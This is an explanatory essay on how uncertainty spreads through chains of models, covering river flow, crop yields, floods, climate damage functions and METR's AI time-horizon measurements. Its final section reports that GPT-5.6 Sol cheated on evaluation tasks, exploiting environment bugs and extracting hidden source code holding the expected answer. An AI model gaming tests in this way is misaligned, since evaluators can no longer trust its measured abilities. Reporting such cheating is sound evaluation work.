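Hattermann, Vetter and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of uncertainty in hydrological climate impact assessment*, applied ANOVA to a climate chain with three factors: the climate model (five global models), the hydrological model (up to 13) and the emission scenario (four). Nine of the hydrological models were regional ones, which users tune to each river, and four were global ones, which use the same general settings everywhere. The study covered nine river basins: the Rhine, Blue Nile, Ganges and Lena, and the upper Niger, upper Amazon, upper Mississippi, upper Yangtze and upper Yellow River.

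For each combination, Hattermann and colleagues calculated how river flow changed between 1971–2000 and 2070–2099. They examined mean flow, high flow (the level that the river exceeds 10% of the time) and low flow (the level that it exceeds 90% of the time). With three factors, the total sum of squares has seven parts: three main effects, three interactions between pairs of factors and one interaction among all three. The climate models' part, for instance, is

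(number of scenarios) × (number of hydrological models) × sum of (average for each climate model − overall average)²

They calculated the shares separately for regional and global hydrological models. Averaging their results over both groups and all nine basins gives the following shares when all four scenarios are included:

| | Climate models | Emission scenarios | Hydrological models |
|---|---|---|---|
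| High flow | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| Mean flow | 57% | 21% | 20% |
| Low flow | 48% | 19% | 30% |

Climate models usually contribute the most spread, mainly because their rainfall projections differ. In a set of 18 climate models under the highest emissions scenario, at least 80% projected the same direction of change in annual rainfall over only 35% of the world's land. Rainfall largely determines the flow of monsoon rivers such as the Blue Nile, where the climate models accounted for about 75% of the spread in mean flow and the hydrological models for only 4% to 7%.

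Hydrological models can add almost nothing to the spread in one basin and be its largest source in another. They matter more when the flow depends on what happens to water after it has fallen. In dry periods, a river depends heavily on groundwater and evaporation, which the models represent in different ways. They also differ in how they represent snow and frozen soil. In the Lena basin in Siberia, hydrological models accounted for 52% of the spread in low flow among the regional models and 64% among the global ones, while climate models accounted for 24% and 14%.

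The scenarios' share of the spread depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers compare. For mean flow, it averaged 27% with only the two lowest-emission scenarios and 39% with the lowest and the highest. For low flow in the Rhine, it rose from 51% to 73% in the regional models. Hattermann and colleagues do not explain why the average share for mean flow was smaller with all four scenarios (21%) than with the two lowest.

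When Hattermann and colleagues ran the hydrological models for the upper Niger with a single climate model, GFDL-ESM2M, the results showed a clear trend towards more water. With all five climate models, some runs showed an increase and others a decrease, with no clear direction overall. An analyst who used only GFDL-ESM2M would have attributed none of the spread to climate models, because a stage with one model cannot vary.

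In the annual results, the three main effects add up to between 91% and 100% of the spread, so interactions are small. Interactions are much larger in some seasons, especially when they involve the climate models. One reason is that higher emissions bring more rain in some climate models and less in others, as in the earlier example. The hydrological models' share also changes with the season. It is considerable in the Ganges during the dry months from November to June, and particularly high in the Lena during the spring flood, when the models must calculate how much snow has built up and how fast it melts.

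Hattermann and colleagues also used an F-test, which checks whether groups differ by more than random scatter would explain. The choice of climate model had a statistically significant effect in every case. The choice between the two lowest scenarios had a significant effect on mean flow in 12 of 18 cases, counting regional and global hydrological models separately in each basin. A small difference in warming can therefore have a detectable effect on rivers, even if that effect is small compared with the disagreement among climate models.

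### Natural variability and missing runs

Some of the spread attributed to the climate models may be natural variability. When each model has only one run, an analyst cannot separate this variability from differences between the models. Evin, Hingray and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty sources in a large ensemble of hydrological projections*, warn that hydrological studies often attribute natural variability to the climate models. Hattermann and colleagues compared 30-year averages, which removes much but not all of the year-to-year variation, and their ANOVA has no separate term for the rest.

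Evin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each projection of river flow from 1976 to 2099. They took the curve as the response to climate change and the fluctuations around it as natural variability. The projections covered 1,735 places in France and used three emission scenarios, 36 regional climate projections and four hydrological models. Natural variability was often about as large as the uncertainty in the response to climate change, and sometimes larger.

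In France, as in the nine basins, the choice of hydrological model mattered much more for low flows than for high flows. But emission scenarios were the largest source of uncertainty for low flows throughout France, whereas climate models had the largest average share in the nine basins. Among those basins, scenarios had their largest share for low flows in the Rhine, which forms part of France's border, so the results are compatible. Evin and colleagues also found that regional climate models contributed far more uncertainty to low flows than global ones. Hattermann and colleagues could not have found this because they used no regional climate models.

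Missing runs in an ensemble cause another difficulty. In the two-by-two table, Y never gives a lower result than X from the same input. But if nobody had run BY, the remaining results would average 15 for X and 10 for Y. Y would seem to give lower results than X only because its one remaining run uses input from A.

Real ensembles usually have many gaps of this kind. The French ensemble combines six global climate models with nine regional ones, but includes only 17 of the 54 possible pairs. An analyst can discard runs until the set is balanced, which wastes information, or use a method that allows for the gaps. Evin and colleagues chose such a method, but it assumes that the effects of the stages are additive, so it has no separate term for interactions.

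### What a share does not mean

A stage's share of the spread can change even when its own uncertainty does not. If two independent stages add typical errors of 3 and 4 units, their variances are 9 and 16, and their shares are 36% and 64%. If researchers halve the second error, its variance falls to 4 and the first stage's share rises to 69%, although the first stage's variance is still 9. Researchers should therefore report each stage's variance as well as its share.

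Shares also depend on the range and distribution the analyst assigns to each input. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2017) shows this with the Ishigami function, a standard test formula with three inputs. The second input accounted for 44% of the variance under one set of distributions, 84% under another and 59% under a third. The third input had a first-order share of zero under the first two sets and 26% under the third.

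How far the result applies beyond the ensemble depends on how the analyst treats its models. In ANOVA, a factor is fixed if the models under study are the only ones of interest, and random if they are a random sample from a larger population. Hattermann and colleagues treated their factors as fixed, so their statistical results apply only to the models and scenarios they used. Treating the climate models as random would have allowed conclusions about climate models in general, but it would have reduced the power to detect differences and required assuming that the five models were a random sample. Hattermann and colleagues found that the five were in most cases representative of a larger set of climate models, which is some reassurance, but the models in that set can also share errors.

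Decomposing the spread cannot reveal an error common to all the models. If every result in the two-by-two table were 15 units too high, the differences from the average would not change, and neither would each stage's share of the spread. A small share is therefore not evidence that a stage's models are accurate.

The standard formulas also assume independent inputs. If the inputs are correlated, part of the variance comes from how they vary together, and an analyst needs a further convention to assign that part to any one input. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasts, whose inputs can easily be correlated.

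Variance is also a poor measure of uncertainty for some outputs, and Puy and colleagues mention those that are highly skewed or have several peaks. Suppose nine runs date an AI milestone to 2030 and a tenth dates it to 2130. All of the variance comes from the tenth run, so the input that sets it apart will look most important, even if the reader only cares about the next decade. Sensitivity analyses of AI timelines have this problem when they include very late dates.

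A stage with a small share of the spread can still change a decision. In the two-by-two table, the downstream stage has a first-order share of only 17%. But if a city must build a reservoir whenever the result exceeds 30, a planner who trusts upstream model B will build if the downstream model is Y but not if it is X.

### Testing whether a ranking is robust

The shares depend on the assumed distributions, so an analyst can repeat the decomposition under several sets of assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links the world economy to the climate. They used the 2007 version without emission controls, with the temperature change in 2100 as the output.

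Nordhaus gave a mean and a standard deviation for each of eight uncertain inputs, and stressed that these were his own judgements and that other researchers would choose differently. The inputs included productivity growth, future population, the total amount of fossil fuel and the cost of a technology that could replace fossil fuels. Another was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, with a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 1.11 °C.

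Borgonovo and colleagues compared 19 sets of input distributions: Nordhaus's original set, 16 with one input's distribution narrowed or widened, and two with all eight narrowed or widened. They took the limits from an earlier study that let the standard deviations fall by 50% or rise by 20%. They ran DICE 10,000 times with the original distributions, which took about 12 hours, and used an emulator for the other 18 sets.

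An input counted as the most important only if its lowest first-order index across the 19 sets exceeded the highest index of every other input. Climate sensitivity met this standard. The cost of the replacement technology came second in 16 sets and future population in the other three. Productivity growth, the amount of fossil fuel and a parameter of the carbon cycle were the three least important inputs in every set. The first-order indices added up to between 0.92 and 0.96, so interactions were small under all the assumptions.

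This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same despite considerable disagreement about how uncertain each input is. An analyst who wanted to narrow the temperature forecast would study climate sensitivity first, whichever of the 19 sets she believed. But rankings are not always stable. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a test of a crop model in which using different distributions changed which input was most important in 22% of cases.

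The DICE test was also fairly mild, because it changed only the spread of the inputs and kept the averages and the equations the same. Researchers disagree by more than that. Within ten years, they assigned 19 different distributions to climate sensitivity alone. A ranking within one model also cannot show how much the choice of model matters. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a comparison of six climate-economy models in which uncertainty about parameters mattered more than differences in structure. This is evidence against assuming that structure always matters more, but the comparison covers only the structural differences among those six models.

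The ranking also applies only to temperature. In DICE, the damage coefficient sets how much economic loss a given amount of warming causes. It affects temperature only indirectly, by changing the size of the economy and therefore its emissions. It affects economic loss directly, and Nordhaus gave it a standard deviation equal to 46% of its mean. If the output were economic loss, the coefficient would account for a much larger share of the spread, and the ranking could be different.

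## When replacing the downstream model changes the answer

Someone who has to act on a forecast may care less about an ensemble's spread than about whether a different model at the last stage would have changed the answer. An analyst can test this by holding the upstream inputs fixed, replacing the downstream model with a defensible alternative and comparing the results. An alternative is defensible if it fits the available evidence about as well as the original and specialists use it for the same purpose.

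### Four tests

Replacing the downstream model can change the size of the result, its sign, the ranking of the options, or the decision. Let f and g be two downstream models, x the input that both receive, and a and b two options, such as two flood defences.

- The size changes if f(x) and g(x) differ by more than the user of the forecast can accept.
- The sign changes if one model gives a gain and the other a loss.
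- The ranking changes if f(x, a) is greater than f(x, b) but g(x, a) is less than g(x, b).
- The decision changes if the user's rule for acting leads to one action with f and another with g.

These need separate tests, because a forecast can fail one and pass the others. Suppose a county is considering three flood schemes, each costing 10 million euros. It can afford only one, and will build the one with the largest benefit if that benefit exceeds the cost. The table gives each scheme's benefit in millions of euros according to model X and four possible replacements, all run on the same climate projection.

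| Downstream model | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C | What changes | What the county builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 6 | 2 | | A |
| P | 36 | 18 | 6 | size | A |
| Q | 12 | 6 | −1 | sign, for C | A |
| R | 12 | 2 | 6 | ranking of B and C | A |
| S | 9 | 6 | 2 | decision | nothing |

Switching to model P triples every figure, yet the county still builds scheme A, while switching to model S lowers only one figure, by a quarter, and the county builds nothing.

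If two models differ mainly by a common factor, as X and P do, the ranking of options stays the same however large the factor is. A comparison between options can therefore be reliable even when their totals are not. The decision whether to build at all is more sensitive to the choice of model, because the cost of a scheme doesn't change with the model.

An analyst should apply the tests to each plausible upstream input separately, because averaging over the inputs first can hide a reversal.

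### Which upstream errors reach the answer

The downstream model also determines which features of its input matter. Suppose two climate projections both average 24 °C over the growing season, but one has steady temperatures and the other includes a week at 36 °C. A crop model that uses only the seasonal average gives the same yield for both. A model in which extreme heat damages the flowers gives a lower yield for the second projection. A projection that gets the average right but the number of very hot days wrong can therefore cause a serious error in the second model and none in the first, so nobody can judge whether a climate projection is accurate enough without knowing which model will use it.

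Ranking climate models by global warming can also be a poor guide to their effect on crops. Müller, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring uncertainties in global crop yield projections in a large ensemble*, compared the crop losses that different climate models produce with each model's climate sensitivity. In the older of their two sets of climate models, IPSL-CM5A-MR had the lowest sensitivity but gave the steepest fall in crop production. Crop models respond to warming over cropland, which was not especially low in IPSL-CM5A-MR.

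### Why crop models disagree about the sign

Crop models calculate growth from sunlight, temperature, water, nutrients and carbon dioxide. More carbon dioxide speeds up photosynthesis in wheat, rice and soybean, and reduces the water plants lose through their leaves. Maize gains less, because its leaves already concentrate carbon dioxide. Heat makes crops ripen sooner, which leaves less time to fill the grain, although warming can raise yields in cold regions. Less rain lowers yields on land without irrigation, and warmer air draws more water out of the soil.

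The projected change in yield is the net result of these gains and losses. Suppose two crop models both project that heat and drought will lower yields by 15%, but one adds 10% for carbon dioxide and the other adds 20%. The first projects a 5% net loss and the second a 5% net gain. A moderate difference in the carbon dioxide effect reverses the sign because the net change is smaller than either effect.

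Müller and his co-authors studied this disagreement by combining nine global crop models with up to 45 climate models from an older international collection and 34 from a newer one, under low, medium and high emissions. The crops were maize, rice, soybean, and spring and winter wheat. Running every combination in full would have taken too much computing, so they replaced each crop model with an emulator, a set of regression equations for each grid cell. Some of the same researchers had already fitted these equations to as many as 1,404 simulations per crop and model, which varied carbon dioxide, temperature, water and fertiliser.

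The table shows how many of the nine crop models projected a loss in total calories by the end of the century, based on each crop model's median result across the climate models.

| | Older climate models | Newer climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Medium emissions | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Under low emissions, most crop models agree on a gain. Under medium emissions with the newer climate models, they split almost evenly between a gain and a loss, so a researcher who used only one could have reported either. The result fails the sign test, though a change of sign matters little if the gain and the loss are both close to zero.

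For maize, the crop models disagree mainly about the size of the change. Under high emissions and with the newer climate models, the crop model pDSSAT gave a median loss of 41%, while the next most pessimistic model, GEPIC, gave 21%. Leaving pDSSAT out would cut the total variance by more than half.

### Where the spread in crop yields comes from

Averaged over the whole study, climate models and crop models contributed about equally to the spread, but this varied by crop. Crop models accounted for most of the variance in maize and spring wheat, and climate models for most of it in soybean and, less clearly, rice. For winter wheat, a large part of the variance came from the interaction between the two. Excluding LPJ-GUESS, a crop model that reacted more strongly than the others to the choice of climate model, removed much of that part.

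Adding the crops together changes the result again. Crop models caused more variance than climate models in maize and both kinds of wheat, which together supply most of the calories, but by the end of the century climate models caused more of the variance in total calories. Müller and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that opposite changes partly cancel, because projections for maize are mostly negative and those for wheat mostly positive. The stage that most needs improving is therefore different for a government concerned with the world's total food supply than for a farmer who grows only maize.

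Much of the disagreement comes from the simulated effect of carbon dioxide. When the simulations left it out, which is unrealistic for a forecast, the crop models agreed more closely and the total variance fell substantially. The crop models' share of the variance still tended to rise, because their variance fell by a smaller proportion than the total.

In contrast, the total variance increased when farmers in the simulations adapted by switching to varieties that keep the original length of the growing season, because the crop models give different estimates of how much these varieties help. This matters for the ranking test because the models may also give different answers about whether to spend money on seed or on irrigation.

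The emulators limit what these results can show. They use only the growing season's average temperature and total rainfall, so they miss changes in hot days or dry spells that leave those two figures the same. They also cover warming only up to 6 °C, and the researchers capped higher values at that limit. Under high emissions, the newer climate models projected warming above the limit on 22% of cropland by the end of the century, so the cap may hide some of the difference between the hottest climate models and the rest.

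The nine crop models are also not all independent of one another. EPIC-TAMU and GEPIC, for example, both developed from an older model called EPIC. Müller and his co-authors doubt that all the projections are equally plausible and call for better tests of individual processes, such as the response to carbon dioxide.

### Replacing both generations of models

The Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison, an international project that runs crop models on common inputs, published projections in 2014 and 2021. The 2021 projections used new or updated versions of both the climate models and the crop models. The table gives the average change in global production by the end of the century under high emissions.

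| | 2014 projections | 2021 projections |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | +1% | −24% |
| Wheat | about +10% | +18% |
| Soybean | +15% | −2% |
| Rice | +23% | +2% |

The average for maize went from almost no change to a large loss, and 85% of the newer combinations of climate and crop model gave a loss. For wheat, 73% gave a gain. The soybean average also changed sign, but results for soybean and rice still differed so much between the newer crop models that neither average can be distinguished from zero.

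It's unclear how much of these shifts comes from the crop models, because the modellers also changed the upstream stages. The newer high-emission scenario has 1,122 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2099, compared with 927 in the older one, and the extra carbon dioxide helps wheat more than maize. The newer climate models also project over half a degree more warming in the main maize regions. Much maize grows in the tropics, where temperatures are already close to what the crop can tolerate.

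The emulator runs used the same crop models with older and newer climate models, so they give a rough idea of how much each kind of model contributed to the change. With the newer climate models, the projected maize loss rose by 9 percentage points in pDSSAT (from 32% to 41%) and by 6 points in GEPIC (from 15% to 21%), compared with the 25-point shift between 2014 and 2021. If the other crop models respond similarly, the newer climate models explain less than half of that shift, and the revised crop models probably explain much of the rest. This is only an indication, because the two exercises used different selections of climate and crop models.

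The shift also shows the risk of discarding an outlier to narrow the range. Of the nine emulated crop models, only the outlier, pDSSAT, gave a larger maize loss with the newer climate models than the 2021 average of −24%.

### Floods and the last statistical step

The last model in a chain can be a curve that takes seconds to fit. Engineers often design flood defences for the 100-year flood, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. A 30-year simulation has only 30 annual maximum flows, so analysts fit a probability distribution to them and extrapolate to estimate the 100-year flood.

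Suppose the median annual maximum is 100 cubic metres per second and the 10-year flood is 150. Two common curves that fit both figures exactly are

log-normal flood = 100 × exp(0.316 × z)

log-logistic flood = 100 × (p / (1 − p))^0.185

Here p is the probability that the largest flow of the year stays below the flood in question, and z is the matching value of the standard normal distribution. For the 10-year flood, p is 0.9 and z is 1.28, and both curves give 150. For the 100-year flood, p is 0.99 and z is 2.33, and the curves give about 209 and 233. A wall built to hold back 220 would therefore contain the 100-year flood on the lower curve but not on the higher one. For the 1,000-year flood, the curves give about 266 and 358.

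In *Uncertainties and their interaction in flood hazard assessment with climate change*, Meresa, Murphy and colleagues (2021) studied how much this choice matters in a complete climate chain for four Irish rivers, the Boyne, Blackwater, Newport and Slaney. They used 12 climate models, five bias-correction methods, 300 parameter sets for one hydrological model and three extreme-value distributions, which makes 54,000 combinations for each river under a single emission scenario. The distributions were the log-normal, the log-logistic and the generalised extreme value, which has an additional parameter for the shape of the tail.

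The largest source of variance in the change in the 100-year flood by the 2080s differed from river to river. In the Newport, it was the choice of distribution (36.3%), ahead of the climate models. In the Boyne, it was bias correction (30%), followed by the distribution (25.5%) and the climate models (22.5%). In the Blackwater (36.5%) and the Slaney, it was the climate models. Interactions accounted for 16% to 25% of the variance. These shares are approximate, since the published figures for the Boyne add up to more than 100%.

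Climate models contributed the largest average share of the uncertainty in the nine river basins discussed in the previous section, but that study stopped at river flow and did not extrapolate to rare floods. An analyst who relied on it to plan work on the Newport would have collected more climate projections and left the largest source of uncertainty unexamined.

The method of analysis also affected which source of uncertainty was largest. When Meresa and colleagues varied one component at a time, the distribution was the largest source in the Slaney, but the climate models were the largest in the variance decomposition. This may be partly because the one-at-a-time analysis measured the size of floods from 1976 to 2100, while the decomposition measured the change between two 30-year periods.

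The direction of the change in flood hazard varied less than its size. The study found that flood hazard would increase on all four rivers, although one method of bias correction gave modest reductions in the more frequent floods on the Newport and Boyne. On the Blackwater, the projected increase in the 50-year flood exceeded 90% with one method and was more modest with the others. A planner can therefore be fairly confident that large floods will get worse, but can't be as confident about how high to build.

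Hydrological parameters contributed only about 5% of the variance (9% in the Boyne). This probably understates hydrological uncertainty as a whole, because the researchers kept only the 300 best of 30,000 random parameter sets and did not test how using a different hydrological model would change the results. Four rivers are also too few to show which stage matters most for which kinds of river.

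### From warming to economic loss

At the economic end of a climate chain, the damage function converts warming into lost output. Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith (2021), in *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change*, compared the effect of this choice with the effect of climate sensitivity. They used two climate models near the ends of the current range, with sensitivities of 2.5 °C and 5.3 °C, and two damage functions with the same form:

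share of output lost = φ × T² / (1 + φ × T²)

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. The coefficient φ is 0.00284 in William Nordhaus's function and 0.01004 in Howard and Sterner's. At 3 °C, the loss is about 2.5% with the Nordhaus function and 8.3% with the Howard and Sterner function. At 6 °C, the losses are 9.3% and 26.5%, respectively. The Nordhaus function is based on damage estimates for warming of only up to 3 °C, so its figure for 6 °C is an extrapolation.

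Replacing the damage function affected global losses about as much as replacing the climate model, and slightly more in the cases tested. In the equation, small losses are roughly proportional to φ and to the square of warming. The second value of φ is about 3.5 times the first, so switching to it multiplies small losses by about 3.5. The higher climate sensitivity is about 2.1 times the lower one, which would multiply losses by about 4.5 if warming rose in proportion. Warming by 2100 rises less than that because the climate takes a long time to reach its final temperature, so the two replacements have similar effects.

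The sign can also change for individual countries. Bjordal and colleagues assumed that productivity peaks at an optimum temperature and falls on either side of it, and chose the curves to match the global damage functions as closely as they could. In every combination of climate model, damage function and emission scenario, Russia gains while India and Sudan lose. Germany starts just below the optimum, so a little warming brings it closer and more carries it past. It therefore gains in some combinations and loses in others. As with crops, the sign is least certain where gains and losses nearly balance.

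The effect of replacing one model also depends on the other model in the chain. Starting from the mild climate model and the mild damage function, replacing either with its more severe alternative raises productivity in cold regions and lowers it in warm ones. Then replacing the other as well lowers productivity almost everywhere. Some of this comes from the method, because the researchers fitted a separate regional curve to each combination, so changing the climate model also changed the curve downstream. Because temperature is the only linking variable, the method also assigns losses from rising seas to countries by temperature, even if they have no coast.

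### Damage to the level of output or to its growth

Both of these damage functions reduce the level of output in a given year. Other economists estimate the effect of climate on the growth rate of output, and Bjordal and colleagues note that the choice between the two approaches is still disputed. This choice can matter more than the choice of coefficient.

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without climate change. If warming lowers the level of output by 0.5%, output is 0.5% below its former path after one year and still 0.5% below it after 80 years. If warming instead lowers annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, output is also about 0.5% below the path after one year, but about a third below it after 80 years, because (1.015 / 1.02)^80 is about 0.67. If the warming then stopped, the loss would stay constant in the first case but keep growing in the second. Some damage functions fall between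 these two, such as the one in the retracted Kotz paper.

The choice also determines whether the timing of warming matters. Under two hypothetical climate policies, warming rises from 1 °C today to 3 °C in 80 years. It rises steadily under the "slow" policy, while under the "fast" policy it reaches 3 °C after 20 years and stays there. If damage depends only on the current temperature, the final loss is the same for both, but if each degree lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, the final loss is roughly 15% with the slow policy and 20% with the fast one.

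The choice of damage model can reverse the ranking of the policies. Suppose the slow policy costs an extra 3% of final output, and a government judges the policies only by output at the end. If warming damages the level of output, the fast policy is better because it is cheaper, but if warming damages growth, the slow policy is better because it avoids about 5 percentage points of loss. Similarly, a climate model that predicts the right final temperature but the wrong timing causes an error in estimated final output only if the damage is to growth.

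### Six models in which parameters mattered more

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest contrary evidence. This comparison of six climate-economy models, discussed in the previous section, found that parameters were more important than model structure.

The six models range from DICE, which treats the world as one economy, to IGSM, which joins a model of many regions and industries to a full climate simulation. The researchers varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. Each team ran its model on a grid of values for these three parameters, and the researchers fitted a simple equation to each model's results. They then ran a million random draws of the parameters through the equations.

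To measure the effect of structure, they divided the standard deviation of the six models' average results by the total standard deviation. Squaring that ratio gives structure's share of the variance, the measure used elsewhere in this section.

| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output in 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Temperature in 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
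| Damages in 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments use it to judge climate rules. The conclusion reverses for this last output in the chain, where differences between models account for most of the variance. Only three of the six models calculate damages and the social cost of carbon, so the shares of variance for those two outputs are less certain than the others.

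The median social cost of carbon was $18 in DICE, $15 in the WITCH model and $2 in the FUND model, which has a different damage function. The 10th to 90th percentile range was $7 to $41 in DICE and $10 to $21 in WITCH, but only about $1 to $6 in FUND. A regulation that cuts emissions at $10 a tonne is worthwhile at the median in DICE and WITCH, but in FUND it is not worthwhile even at the 95th percentile, which is $7. The choice of model therefore changes the decision, and an analyst who only varied the three parameters within FUND would be very unlikely to discover this.

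The discount rate used to calculate present value is another downstream choice. The US government's estimate for 2020 was $41 a tonne when it discounted future harm by 3% a year and $13 when it used 5%. With the same projected damages, the benefits of a regulation costing $20 a tonne would therefore exceed its cost at 3% but not at 5%.

### Why the findings differ

The six-model comparison found a small role for model structure partly because the parameters it varied were so uncertain. Gillingham and colleagues surveyed economists about long-run growth and arrived at a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. Over 90 years, an extra 1.12 points a year makes the economy about 2.7 times as large. A range that wide accounts for most of the variance in the results. The crop study did not vary the parameters within each crop model, so its results cannot show whether structure matters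 more than parameters.

The design also kept the models closer together, since similar starting values were bound to produce fairly similar average temperatures. Each team adjusted its model to produce the same range of growth in output per person. All six models started with a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C, and many used the same population forecasts. The models still responded differently to changes in climate sensitivity. One extra degree added about 1 °C to warming by 2100 in the most responsive model and only about 0.4 °C in the least responsive.

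Whether an uncertainty counts as parametric or structural also depends on the set-up, as it did in GATE. The two damage functions that Bjordal and her co-authors use differ only in φ, so the choice between them could count as either. The six-model comparison did not vary any parameter of the damage function, so uncertainty about damages appears only as a difference between models. This is probably one reason structure looks so much more important for the social cost of carbon than for temperature.

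## Models that fit the same data and forecast different futures

Several curves can match past measurements equally well and then separate. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in each of five periods, give or take some measurement error. An exponential curve fits this record. So does a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling K:

value after n periods = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^n)

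| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by about 3%, too little to detect if each measurement might be off by 10%. After 15 periods the highest curve is 34 times the lowest. Goodness of fit measures only how well the curves match the existing data, so a forecaster needs another basis for choosing among them, such as knowledge of what would cause a ceiling.

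Many AI forecasts start from the series of time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Researchers disagree about what values the points should have and which curve to draw through them.

### From task results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon to express AI systems' abilities in human terms. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and more than 20 hours.

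METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of experience on average, asking them to work as quickly as possible, and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If nobody tries or finishes a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

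METR fits a curve to each system's results that relates the probability of success to the task length t:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is also a logistic curve, but it runs over task length, not over calendar time. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

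horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the fitted slope. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. The newer model's horizon is 2.4 times as long at 50% success but only 1.4 times as long at 80%, because its fitted slope is shallower (a β of about 0.6 instead of 0.8).

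METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. The series is itself a short chain, so errors in the tasks and their timing pass into the horizons and then into the trend. How well a horizon reflects performance on real work is a separate question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

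### How far one horizon can move

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and examined how much other choices mattered. It had penalized large values of β (regularization), making every fitted curve too shallow. This mistake had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to 20%.

The table shows how some other changes affect Claude Opus 4.6, which was the top model at the time and therefore the most sensitive.

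| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the horizon falls when the model gets credit for more successes. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there worsen the fit considerably. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. Hardly any results constrain the curve at that end, since no task is longer than 30 hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner.

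METR tried about ten other ways to fit the curve, including some with thicker tails and some with no fixed formula. These alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models performed best on task families left out of the fit.

The fall in Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. The improvement looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR thinks a few long tasks can change the result a lot. For most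 other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on the whole, because an upward error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. To adjust for this, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The result is very uncertain because, in the simulations, the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

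All the values in the table lie inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to about 60 hours, though the lowest is barely inside. METR builds that interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts, so it mainly reflects how much the result might change with other tasks. METR concludes that the choice of tasks, which often moves a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction, matters more than the method of analysis. That is fair about the size of the effects, but most of METR's alternative methods lower the recent 50% horizons, so the published values may be too high as a group even if each one is inside its interval.

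Other corrections have the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out. This makes tasks look harder for humans and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### One model with three horizons

The rules for scoring an attempt can matter more than any of these statistical choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

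| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 months |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19 months |
| As success | over 270 hours | | under 12 months |

The last column uses the earlier formula for the date of an AI milestone, assuming a doubling time of 4 months. An error in the starting horizon usually shifts that date only modestly, but this error is a factor of more than 20.

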